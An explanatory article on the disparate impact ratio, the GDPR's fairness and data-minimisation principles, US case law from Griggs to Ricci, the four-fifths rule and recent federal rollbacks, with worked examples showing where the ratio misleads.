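# Disparate impact as a measure of fairness: the ratio, the GDPR, and what happens when data are removed for privacy

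## Classifiers, protected groups and personal data: the basic ideas

Disparate impact is a doctrine of US civil rights law under which a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful because it burdens one group, such as women or an ethnic minority, more than another, even if nobody meant it to. Computer scientists later turned the idea into a number, the disparate impact ratio, which is the share of the worse-off group that gets a favourable decision divided by the share of the better-off group that does. The EU's main law on personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), makes fairness a core principle but contains no such number. It also requires organisations to hold no more personal data than they need, which sometimes means giving up the data required to find a gap between groups.

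### A lender and its model

Take a lender that uses a statistical model to decide on 1,000 loan applications a month. It has records of past loans. Each record holds some facts about the borrower (income, debts, years at the current address, postcode), which are the *features*, and one fact about what happened later, whether the borrower repaid, which is the *label*. Together the records are the *training data*. A learning algorithm searches them for patterns that connect features to labels and produces a *classifier*, a rule that takes the features of a new applicant, whose label nobody knows yet, and returns a guess. That guess is the *prediction*. (Usage varies: Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in the chapter *Classification* of their textbook on fairness in machine learning, use "label" for the recorded outcome and for the classifier's guess alike.)

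Most classifiers work in two steps. The model gives each applicant a score, such as an estimated probability of repayment, and the lender approves everyone with a score above a *cut-off*. If the model is good, a score of 0.8 means that about 80 in 100 applicants with that score repay, so it describes the group more than any one person.

The best cut-off depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. If refusing a good borrower costs as much as approving a bad one, the best cut-off is one half, but this is rarely true for lenders. Suppose a repaid loan earns €1,000 and a default loses €4,000. For an applicant with repayment probability p, the expected gain from approval is 1,000p − 4,000(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 0.8. So the lender refuses someone with a score of 0.75, although that person would probably repay. For this reason, Sargeant and Magnusson (2024), in *Formalising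 Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, write the prediction and the decision as separate functions. A lender can change how many people in each group get a loan by moving the cut-off from 0.8 to 0.7, without changing its model.

### Protected attributes, selection rates and proxies

A *protected attribute* is a characteristic, such as sex or ethnic origin, on which the law forbids discrimination. Protected attributes vary by country and by the kind of decision. EU law protects the most attributes in employment: sex, age, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, and racial or ethnic origin (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023, *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*). For goods and services, including loans, the EU directives cover only sex and racial or ethnic origin, though member states may protect more.

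Income is on neither list. Sargeant and Magnusson imagine a lender whose algorithm turns people down for owning an Android phone instead of an iPhone. Many people would call that unfair, and yet under UK law, which is close to EU law on this point, it is not unlawful in itself, because neither spending habits nor poverty is a protected attribute. (It could become unlawful if Android ownership differed sharply between ethnic groups, since the rule would then burden one of them more.)

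The *selection rate* of a group is the share of its members who receive the favourable decision. If 600 of the lender's applicants are men and 400 are women, and it approves 360 of the men and 180 of the women, the selection rates are 60% and 45%. In symbols, the rate for group a is P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a), where Ŷ = 1 stands for approval and A for the protected attribute. It must be clear which decision is favourable, because default is usually coded as the "positive" outcome in models that predict it, and a high rate of positives is then bad for the group. Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, point out that group statistics offer a guarantee only to the average member, not to individuals or subgroups, so equal rates for men and women are compatible with a very low rate for, say, women over sixty.

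A *proxy* is a feature, or a combination of features, that lets someone partly infer a protected attribute. Postcode is the usual example for ethnic origin. Single proxies are often weak. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan mention visits to the website Pinterest, which in the United States had a small correlation with being female, far too small to infer anyone's sex. But weak proxies add up. If two groups are of equal size and a feature follows a bell curve in each, with the averages a fifth of a standard deviation apart, the best possible guess at someone's group from that feature is right 54% of the time. With 100 such features, independent of one another, this rises to 84%, and with 400 to 98%. Real features overlap, so accuracy usually rises more slowly, but a browsing history or a bank statement contains many of them.

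Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan imagine a start-up that predicts income from DNA. DNA carries information about ancestry, and in some countries ancestry correlates with income, so the model would use ancestry even if nobody designed it to, because that makes its predictions more accurate.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

The lender could disadvantage women by deducting points from every female applicant. It could also refuse everyone who works part-time. That rule doesn't mention sex, but it disadvantages women more than men wherever more women than men work part-time. US lawyers call the deduction *disparate treatment* and discuss the part-time rule under *disparate impact*. The corresponding EU terms are direct and indirect discrimination.

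*Direct discrimination* occurs when someone treats a person less favourably than another in a comparable situation on grounds of a protected attribute. *Indirect discrimination* occurs when an apparently neutral rule or practice puts members of a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless it serves a legitimate aim by means that are appropriate and necessary. Weerts and colleagues illustrate the difference with a height requirement for police recruits. A rule that bars anyone shorter than 1.70 metres excludes a large majority of women, but it selects by height rather than sex, so the EU's Court of Justice treated such a rule as a matter of indirect discrimination. An employer can try to justify an indirectly discriminatory rule, whereas the law allows only a few narrow exceptions for direct discrimination.

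Some authors treat the American and European terms as equivalent. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) gives "disparate impact" as the US name for indirect discrimination. The US Supreme Court developed the concept in *Griggs v Duke Power* in 1971, and US law then influenced EU law, as *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (2025) recounts. Treating these two terms as equivalent works well enough. Equating disparate treatment with direct discrimination can mislead, because only disparate treatment requires an intention to discriminate. Most real cases of algorithmic discrimination would therefore fall outside disparate treatment, according to *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), but many of them could still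 come under direct discrimination in the EU.

European courts treat a feature that is inseparable from a protected attribute as if it were the attribute itself. The standard example is pregnancy as a proxy for sex. A lender that deletes the column for sex but marks applicants down for pregnancy still discriminates directly. Weerts (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, proposes a two-step test for algorithms, which checks first whether a feature can stand in for the attribute and then whether the algorithm uses it that way. A postcode that is only loosely correlated with ethnic origin would probably not count as inseparable, so a claimant would more naturally argue indirect discrimination.

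Computer scientists use these terms even more loosely. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton and colleagues, 2018) defines treatment disparity as an algorithm formally treating members of different groups differently, and impact disparity as outcomes differing between groups. Neither definition depends on intent or justification. So a computer scientist who reports disparate impact has usually reported a difference in selection rates, and a court would still have to consider the lender's reasons for it.

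### The GDPR in outline

The GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), governs what organisations may do with information about people. Under its opening chapter, *General provisions*, it applies mainly to "controllers", who decide why and how to process personal data, and "processors", who handle the data on their behalf. It covers a lender established in the EU, wherever its servers are, and a lender elsewhere that offers loans to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. Purely private and household activity is exempt.

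*Personal data* means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A person can be identified indirectly, for example through a customer number or location data. The lender's whole file on an applicant is therefore personal data, and so is the score. Under the Regulation, the scoring is profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate things like someone's economic situation or reliability.

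For some kinds of data the rules are stricter. Article 9 forbids the processing of *special category data* unless one of its listed exceptions applies, for example explicit consent or the defence of a legal claim. It is easy to assume that these are the protected attributes under another name, but the lists overlap only in part:

| Characteristic | Protected in employment (EU directives) | Protected in goods and services (EU directives) | Special category data (GDPR) |
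|---|---|---|---|
| Racial or ethnic origin | yes | yes | yes |
| Sex | yes | yes | no |
| Age | yes | no | no |
| Religion or belief | yes | no | yes |
| Disability | yes | no | yes, as health data |
| Sexual orientation | yes | no | yes |
| Trade union membership | no | no | yes |
| Income | no | no | no |

The top two rows are the relevant ones for the lender. It may not discriminate by sex or ethnic origin. It can record an applicant's sex under the ordinary rules for personal data, but to record ethnic origin it also needs an exception under Article 9.

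Article 5 of the Regulation sets out its general principles. Article 5(1)(a) requires controllers to process personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, explains the *fairness principle* in *How do we ensure fairness in AI?* (2023) as using data in ways people would reasonably expect and without unjustified adverse effects on them. Article 5(1)(c) sets out *data minimisation*, which requires that the data be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. The article does not rank the two principles, and a controller must be able to demonstrate that it complies with both. The ICO notes that minimisation does not stop an AI system from processing personal data, provided the organisation can say which data it needs for its purpose. The word "adequate" means that a lender can hold too little data as well as too much.

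### Three ways to remove data

People say that an organisation has "removed" sensitive data when it has done one of three rather different things.

The lender may never have collected the attribute. In that case, its form has no question about ethnic origin and the company has no record of it, but applicants' postcodes and bank statements still contain proxies for it.

The lender may hold the attribute but keep it from the model, which computer scientists call *unawareness*. For example, the lender's compliance department knows which applicants are women, but the classifier gets every column except that one. In a halfway version, which Lipton and colleagues examine, the learning algorithm uses the attribute during training but produces a classifier that does not need it to decide on a new applicant. In either version, the lender can still compare decisions across groups.

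Or it may alter the data so that nobody can tell whom a record describes. It might remove names and account numbers, replace birth dates with ten-year age bands, cut the last digits from postcodes, and perhaps add random noise to incomes. Removing names is seldom enough, because of *quasi-identifiers*, attributes such as postcode and birth date that can single out a person when combined. If re-identification remains possible, the records are still personal data, according to the European Commission's *Definitions of "personal data" and "processing"*, whereas anonymous records fall outside the GDPR. *Pseudonymisation* lies between the two, and means that the controller replaces the identifying details and keeps the key separately. EU legislators are reworking this part of the law. The member states agreed their position in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They would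 keep the present definition of personal data and clarify what pseudonymisation is and when a person counts as identifiable, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). As of late October, the member states were waiting for the European Parliament to settle its own position before negotiating.

An anonymised table can keep a column for sex or ethnic origin, since anonymisation has to break the link to a particular person. But some columns, such as postcode, are both quasi-identifiers and proxies for ethnic origin. A lender that coarsens postcodes to protect privacy therefore also changes what its model can infer about ethnic groups, even if it doesn't intend to.

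Now suppose the lender never asked about sex. It knows that it approved 540 of its 1,000 applicants, and it learns from a market survey that 400 of the applicants were women. Those totals are consistent with approving no women and 90% of the men, or all the women and about 23% of the men. To measure the gap between the groups, the lender needs to know both the decision and the group for each applicant, or at least for a random sample of them. But data minimisation, and for ethnic origin Article 9 as well, give it reasons not to collect data on group membership.

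## Where disparate impact came from and its standing in US law

American employers have had a legal reason to compare selection rates since March 1971, when the US Supreme Court decided *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The case arose under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Title VII allowed professionally developed ability tests that were not "designed, intended or used to discriminate", and some employers took this to permit any professional test, regardless of whom it excluded, as long as they did not intend to discriminate. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, disagreed from 1966 on. It later explained in *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) that it considered intent irrelevant, and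 a test that screened out more minority applicants unlawful unless the employer could show that it measured or predicted job performance.

### Griggs v. Duke Power

Duke Power ran a steam station at Draper, North Carolina, with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until Title VII took effect in July 1965, the company put Black workers only in its Labor Department, where the highest wage was below the lowest wage in the other four departments. It then opened those departments, but required a high school diploma from workers transferring out of Labor. New recruits to those departments needed a diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests. A few months later, the company let existing employees without a diploma transfer if they passed two tests, the Wonderlic, a short test of general intelligence, and the Bennett test of mechanical comprehension. The pass marks were close to the national median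 for high school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed.

In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In another case, the EEOC had found that 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included the Wonderlic and the Bennett. The ratios of the Black rate to the white rate are 0.35 and 0.10, although the Court didn't calculate them. There was also evidence that the diploma had little to do with the work. White employees without diplomas who had joined before the company required one continued to do their jobs well and win promotions.

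The Supreme Court accepted the lower courts' finding that Duke Power had not intended to discriminate. The company had even paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who wanted to finish high school. All eight participating justices still ruled for the Black employees. Chief Justice Burger wrote that Congress had aimed Title VII at the consequences of employment practices, and that a requirement with discriminatory effects must have a "manifest relationship to the employment in question". Duke Power had adopted both requirements without studying whether they predicted job performance.

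### The four-fifths rule

*Griggs* did not specify how large a difference must be before an employer has to justify it, so lower courts decided case by case. In 1975 one federal appeals court found the difference between 5.3% and 2.23% large enough, while another found the difference between 4.27% and 2.01% too small.

The 80% threshold that later caught on came from California. In 1971 the state's Fair Employment Practice Commission set up a panel of 32 professionals, the Technical Advisory Committee on Testing. In October 1972 it published the panel's work in the first government document to use an 80% rule, according to *Shortcomings of the 80% Rule* (Thomas, 2009). A difference in rejection rates counted as an adverse effect only if it was statistically significant at the 0.05 level, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time, and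 if the protected group's acceptance rate was below 80% of the other group's. The 80% figure therefore began as a safe harbour for employers. It mattered most to large employers, because with enough applicants even a trivial difference is statistically significant.

The US Labor Department adopted the idea in 1974. By the end of 1976, the EEOC and the other federal agencies had different guidelines, and the Carter administration pushed them to agree on a single set. The EEOC, the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Labor and Justice issued it together in August 1978 as the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures.

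The rule stands at 29 CFR 1607.4(D), in the regulations of the EEOC (2024). The agencies will generally regard a selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group that is "less than four-fifths" of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, and will generally not regard a higher rate that way. If an employer hires 60 of 100 white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants, the ratio is 0.75 and the rule applies. But the same paragraph contains several provisos, which take up more room than the rule itself:

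- A smaller difference can still count if it is "significant in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer has discouraged a group from applying.
- A larger difference may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting has made the pool of minority or female applicants unusual.
- Where the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may look at a longer period, or at the effect of the same procedure elsewhere.
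- Where an employer has not kept the data, the agencies may infer adverse impact from that failure, if the group is also underrepresented in the job compared with the labour market.

The last proviso matters for any employer thinking of deleting applicants' race or sex to protect their privacy. The Guidelines tell employers to keep records of impact by sex and by race or ethnic group, and an employer without them is in a worse position than one whose records show a ratio of 0.85. This is nearly the reverse of the GDPR's starting point. (The Uniform Guidelines cover employment only, so they don't bind a lender.)

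The agencies said in 1978 that the rule was a rule of thumb for directing enforcement towards serious discrepancies, not a legal definition of discrimination. Some employers and professionals had asked for a test of statistical significance instead, while some civil rights groups thought the rule would let unlawful discrimination through. The agencies replied that most employers don't hire enough people for most jobs to rely mainly on significance tests, and that courts had found adverse impact without one, as in *Griggs*. That reply is fair for a firm that fills six posts a year, but weaker for software that scores a million applicants.

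Computer scientists have often treated the rule as more than this. Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*, write that many efforts to make algorithms fair refer to it as a measure of compliance with anti-discrimination law. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, object that a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find a violation, and that courts give more weight to significance tests. They also think that the rule is used only outside court, by regulators short of resources. This goes a little too far, since the Supreme Court has compared pass rates with the 80% standard. But they are right on the main point, because the ratio bears only on the first step of a longer legal test.

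The Guidelines also set out a "bottom line" policy, under which the agencies would usually not examine the parts of a hiring process if the whole had no adverse impact. The agencies presented this as a choice about where to spend their effort and left the courts to decide whether an employer could still be liable for one part. The Supreme Court decided that it could in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Connecticut had given candidates for promotion a written test, which 54% of the Black candidates and 80% of the white candidates passed, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the white ones. The Court held, by five votes to four, that this overall result was no defence against the Black candidates who had failed the test, because Title VII protects individuals and not only the group as a whole.

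### The three-step test

A disparate impact case under Title VII now has three steps.

First, the plaintiffs must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. They have to choose whom to compare with whom, and that choice can decide the case. Watkins and her co-authors point out that the right comparison for a fire service in Brooklyn might be with the population of Brooklyn or of all New York City. Second, the employer must show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Third, even if the employer succeeds, the plaintiffs can win by showing that another practice would serve the employer's needs with less disparate impact and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

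The second step has been the most contested. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), Filipino and Alaska Native workers held most of the unskilled jobs in Alaskan salmon canneries, and white workers held most of the better-paid jobs outside the canning line. The Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to four, that comparing these two workforces did not prove disparate impact, and that the plaintiffs should have looked at who was qualified for the better jobs. The Court also made it much easier for employers to justify a practice. An employer had only to produce some evidence that the practice significantly served its legitimate goals, and the plaintiffs then had to persuade the court that it didn't.

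Congress reversed much of this in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote disparate impact into the text of Title VII for the first time. The Act requires the employer to prove its justification under the standard quoted above. Plaintiffs still have to identify a particular practice, unless the elements of the decision process can't be separated for analysis. That exception could matter for a learned model in which hundreds of features interact.

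In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court held, five to four, that the Fair Housing Act also covers disparate impact, although the Act does not explicitly mention it. A Dallas non-profit had challenged how the state allocated tax credits for low-income housing. The state had approved credits for 49.7% of the proposed units in areas where fewer than one resident in ten was white, and for 37.4% in areas where more than nine in ten were, which tended to keep poor Black families out of white suburbs. Justice Kennedy's opinion set a "robust causality requirement", under which a plaintiff who shows a statistical disparity must also identify a policy that causes it. The non-profit lost when the case went back to the trial court, because it had not identified such a policy.

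### Why the Court set no threshold, and what Ricci added

Clara Watson, a Black employee of a bank in Fort Worth, applied for four promotions, and each time her white supervisors chose a white candidate. The bank had no formal criteria and relied on the supervisors' judgement. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the Supreme Court held that disparate impact analysis applies to such subjective decisions as well as to test and diploma requirements.

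This worried even some of the justices who agreed with it. A company can check whether a typing test predicts typing performance, but it's much harder to validate a supervisor's hunch, and a company that can't defend its decisions may instead adjust them to make its statistics look acceptable. Justice O'Connor, writing for four justices, warned that employers might adopt quotas. For that reason, and because statistics vary so much in quality, the four declined to endorse any numerical threshold. They observed that critics had attacked the four-fifths rule on technical grounds and that courts had used it only as a rule of thumb. The usual alternative was to set a threshold in standard deviations, which measure how far a result lies from what chance would produce. The four rejected a fixed threshold of that kind too, and said courts should judge each disparity in context.

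*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) concerned an employer that did try to fix its numbers. In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, held exams for promotion in its fire department. On the exam for lieutenant, the results were as follows:

| Group | Took the exam | Passed | Pass rate | Ratio to the white pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 43 | 25 | 58% | 1 |
| Black | 19 | 6 | 32% | 0.54 |
| Hispanic | 15 | 3 | 20% | 0.34 |

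No Black candidate ranked high enough on the list to fill any of the vacancies then open. Fearing a disparate impact suit, the city threw out the results. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter who had passed the exams sued the city and won by five votes to four. The Court treated the city's decision as disparate treatment because the city had acted on the race of the successful candidates. That was lawful only if the city had a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise have lost a disparate impact case. The ratios of 0.54 and 0.34 were enough for the first step of such a case, but the city lacked a strong basis because it had no good evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job or that it had turned down an equally good alternative.

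After *Ricci*, the timing of a correction matters. The Court said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. Discarding results people have already earned is far riskier. The 1991 Act also forbids employers to adjust employment test scores, or to use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, sex or the other Title VII attributes. So a company that finds a low ratio in its hiring software can look for a better model, but it can't lower the pass mark for the group that did worse.

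Justice Scalia agreed with the result in *Ricci* and wrote separately that the Court was only postponing the bigger question of whether the disparate impact provisions are compatible with the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

### The federal retreat since 2025

In Executive Order 14281, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy", signed on 23 April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact when they enforce anti-discrimination law. This order is the basis for most of the administration's later actions on disparate impact, including the legal opinion that Clark Hill's *DOJ Opinion on EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines* (2026) explains to employers. The EEOC and the Departments of Justice and Energy rescinded guidance within the year, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

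In December 2025 the Justice Department also removed disparate impact from its regulations on federally funded programmes, and other departments changed theirs in 2026. The Transportation Department announced on 10 June that its civil rights rules would prohibit "only intentional discrimination", according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). The Education Department followed on 23 July with a rule that took effect immediately, without public comment. Regulators had applied the old standard most visibly to school discipline, because American schools suspend and expel Black pupils more often than others. The department said that fear of enforcement had pushed schools into racial balancing. In a joint letter, 60 civil rights and education groups replied that discrimination is not always explicit. KFF's *HHS's Elimination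 of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) covers a similar final rule from the Department of Health and Human Services.

The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, gave up disparate impact cases in August. It argued that such cases exceed its authority and in effect require companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau changed its disparate impact regulations, and fair housing groups sued it in May.

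The EEOC has also moved to stop collecting workforce data. Since 1966 it has required companies with at least 100 employees, and federal contractors with at least 50, to report the make-up of their workforce every year on a form called the EEO-1. On 21 July 2026 the commissioners voted two to one to propose ending this requirement (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection after 60 years*). The chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the reports may promote racial stereotyping and encourage employers to discriminate in order to diversify. Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against, said the agency was "kneecapping its ability to protect workers". Public comments were due by 24 August (Morrissette, 2026, *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied*).

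The EEO-1 counts employees, not applicants, so nobody can calculate a selection rate from it. But it shows the EEOC which employers have surprisingly few women or minority workers in a kind of job, and the agency has used it to set priorities and inform some investigations. Without it, the EEOC would often have to wait for a complaint from a rejected applicant, who rarely knows how the others fared.

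The EEOC also wants to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule. The White House was reviewing the proposal in October 2026, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Later that month, the EEOC revoked its guidance on how employers may use arrest and conviction records, according to Law360's *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance*.

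### The argument over the Constitution

The government makes its fullest legal case in a 25-page opinion by the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that advises the executive branch on the law. The department published the opinion on 9 June 2026. It covers the EEOC's interpretations of Title VII, including the Uniform Guidelines.

The Office argues that an employer that may be liable for unequal outcomes, whatever it intended, will avoid them by hiring and promoting by race. It concludes that the guidelines therefore work as a "qualified racial-proportionality mandate" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2026), which the government may not impose. The Office would keep disparate impact only as a way to "smoke out intentional discrimination" (quoted in Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional*, 2026). Under this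 reading, an employer is liable only when the disparity strongly suggests that it meant to discriminate.

In practice, an employer could use aptitude tests, SAT scores or criminal background checks if it could show that they were reasonable, useful or served a valid business purpose. The plaintiff would have to prove both that the practice caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative with less disparity exists. These requirements are hard to reconcile with the 1991 Act. The employer's burden looks much like the one in *Wards Cove*, which Congress replaced, and under the Act plaintiffs can win without proposing an alternative if the employer can't prove business necessity.

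Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, also rejects the premise. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), she argues that the law protects workers of every race and both sexes equally and forbids only unjustified disparities. An employer is not liable merely because its ratio is low if its test is job-related and there is no less discriminatory alternative. She adds that the doctrine is one of the few legal incentives to check whether AI hiring tools measure anything relevant to the job.

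Burrows describes the law accurately, but the worry about quotas predates this administration. O'Connor raised it in *Watson*, and Kennedy raised it again in *Inclusive Communities*. Validation studies cost money and lawsuits are uncertain, so an employer with a good test might still adopt quotas to avoid having to defend it. Both justices kept the doctrine but demanded better proof from plaintiffs, and the Office's remedy goes much further.

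### What agencies can drop and what remains

An agency can stop bringing cases and withdraw its own regulations and guidance, but it can't repeal a statute. The opinion binds only the EEOC, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* notes. It doesn't amend Title VII or end private or state-law claims, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). How much of disparate-impact law survives therefore depends on where each rule came from.

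| Area | Source of the disparate impact rule | Can private plaintiffs still sue? |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Text of Title VII, since 1991 | Yes |
| Housing | Fair Housing Act, as the Supreme Court read it in 2015 | Yes |
| Programmes with federal funding, such as schools and hospitals | Agency regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act | No |

The rescissions have the most effect in the last row. Title VI forbids only intentional discrimination, and the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals can't sue to enforce the agencies' disparate impact regulations, so parents had no disparate impact claim of their own under Title VI when the Education Department withdrew its rule.

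In employment, rescinding the Uniform Guidelines would remove the four-fifths rule from federal regulations, but plaintiffs could still prove a disparity with statistics, as they did in *Griggs* before the rule existed. Private suits are an imperfect replacement for a public agency because they may not attract many lawyers. The 1991 Act allows compensatory and punitive damages only for intentional discrimination, so a disparate impact plaintiff can generally win only back pay and a court order.

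States have their own discrimination laws, such as California's Fair Employment and Housing Act, and a federal opinion about Title VII doesn't change them. In 1980 California's enforcement agency accused San Francisco under that act of discriminating against Black firefighters. The pass rates on an exam for promotion to lieutenant were 47.8% for white candidates and 18.18% for Black candidates, a ratio of 0.38, as the court recorded in *City and County of San Francisco v. Fair Employment & Housing Com* (1987).

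Employers face legal risk whether or not they keep testing their hiring tools for disparate impact, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). If they test and act on the results, they may face a claim like the one in *Ricci*. If they stop testing, they may lose a private or state case that they could have foreseen. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) advises employers to expect defendants to use the Justice Department's arguments in court, where judges would have to decide whether the 1991 Act is constitutional.

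### The Montgomery County case

On 19 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education*. The parents who brought the case claim that a public body intentionally discriminated, in violation of the Equal Protection Clause of the Constitution. Since *Washington v. Davis* (1976), plaintiffs making such a claim have had to prove a discriminatory purpose, not only an unequal effect. The case was not brought under Title VII and does not test disparate impact liability.

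The county, a suburb of Washington, D.C., has four selective middle schools. The share of Asian American pupils admitted fell after the county changed its admissions policy to consider poverty at applicants' previous schools, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026). Pupils now enter a lottery if they score high enough on standardised tests, and those from more affluent schools, where Asian American pupils are concentrated, need higher scores. The parents say the county designed the policy to admit more Black and Latino pupils at their children's expense, while the county calls it a colour-blind lottery.

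The lower courts dismissed the suit because Asian American pupils made up a larger share of those admitted than of those who applied, so their selection rate was above the average for all applicants. The parents reply that this benchmark would let a government set racial targets and hit them without anyone examining its motives. The Court will decide only whether plaintiffs who challenge a neutral admissions policy must show that their group suffered an overall disparate impact relative to its share of the applicants. PRRAC (2026), a civil rights research group, points out that a lower court could still uphold the policy if the parents win on that question. The group worries that the justices might go beyond the question and cast doubt on race-neutral policies that aim at diversity.

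## The disparate impact ratio: definition, calculation and failures

American courts never settled on a formula for disparate impact, but a computer program needs one. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, generalised the four-fifths rule into a definition that works on any table of decisions, as long as the table records each person's group and whether that person got the favourable decision. The disparate impact ratio is

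DI = P(favourable decision | disadvantaged group) / P(favourable decision | advantaged group)

where the vertical bar means "given that the person belongs to". In their definition, a data set has disparate impact if DI is 0.8 or lower. (The federal guidelines require a ratio *below* four-fifths, so the two versions disagree about an employer at exactly 0.8.)

The statistical parity difference uses the same two rates but subtracts them:

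SPD = P(favourable decision | advantaged group) − P(favourable decision | disadvantaged group)

Arcolezi, Makhlouf and Palamidessi (2023), in *(Local) Differential Privacy has NO Disparate Impact on Fairness*, subtract in this order, so a positive number means that the disadvantaged group does worse. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, subtracts in the opposite order. Readers therefore need to check each paper's sign convention before comparing results.

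### A worked example

An employer's software screens 400 women and 600 men, and selects 120 of the women and 300 of the men. The selection rates are 30% and 50%, so the disparate impact ratio is 0.30/0.50 = 0.60 and the statistical parity difference is 20 percentage points.

A z-test shows whether luck could explain the gap. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses this test alongside the ratio. The test divides the gap by its standard error, the typical size of the gap that luck would produce if both groups had the same chance of selection. The employer selects 42% of all applicants, so the standard error is √(0.42 × 0.58 × (1/400 + 1/600)), or about 0.032, and z is 0.20/0.032, or about 6.3. The usual threshold for significance is 1.96, and luck would produce a gap this large less than once in a billion tries.

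### Labels, predictions and the cut-off

The formula works on both the labels in the training data and a model's predictions, but the two ratios can be very different. In the Adult data set, a standard test set drawn from US census records, 30.4% of the men and 10.9% of the women earn more than $50,000. If we treat a high income as the favourable outcome, as Barach does, the ratio is 0.36 before anyone has trained a model. This ratio describes the people in the data, and no employer or lender is responsible for it.

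A model can have a lower ratio than its labels. Suppose that 30% of the women and 50% of the men in the worked example are qualified, which is a ratio of 0.60. The software can't identify them exactly, so it gives every applicant a score of either 0.7 or 0.2. The scores are calibrated: among both women and men, 70% of the people with the higher score and 20% of those with the lower one are qualified. These rates imply that 80 women and 360 men have the higher score. If the employer selects everyone with a 0.7, the selection rates are 20% for women and 60% for men, and the ratio falls to 0.33. The employer then rejects most of the women, including 64 who are qualified.

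The cut-off matters just as much. Suppose now that the scores follow a bell curve in each group, with the men's average about half a standard deviation higher. Moving the cut-off gives these results:

| Men selected | Women selected | DI | SPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78% | 0.86 | 12 points |
| 50% | 30% | 0.60 | 20 points |
| 10% | 3.5% | 0.35 | 6 points |

The software and the applicants are the same in every row. An employer that takes almost everyone passes the four-fifths rule, and one that takes only the best few fails it badly, although its gap in selection rates between groups is the smallest of the three in percentage points.

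### Very high rates, very low rates, and sample size

Suppose a bank's automatic identity check accepts 97% of the customers from one ethnic group and 99.5% from another. The ratio is 0.97, which looks excellent, but the bank rejects 3% of the first group and 0.5% of the second, a rate six times as high. If a scholarship goes to 2% of the applicants from one group and 3% from another, the ratio is 0.67, which fails even though the rates differ by only one percentage point.

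Calculating the ratio from refusals changes both verdicts. The lower refusal rate divided by the higher is 0.17 for the bank and 0.99 for the scholarship. Arithmetic alone can't determine which version to use. Someone has to decide whether the favourable decision is a rare benefit or one that nearly everyone gets, where the harm comes from being refused.

The ratio is also unreliable in small samples. If an employer selects 3 of 10 women and 4 of 10 men, the ratio is 0.75, below the 0.8 threshold, but selecting one more woman would give exact parity. Even if all 20 applicants had the same 40% chance of selection, the ratio would fall below 0.8 for one sex or the other about two times in three.

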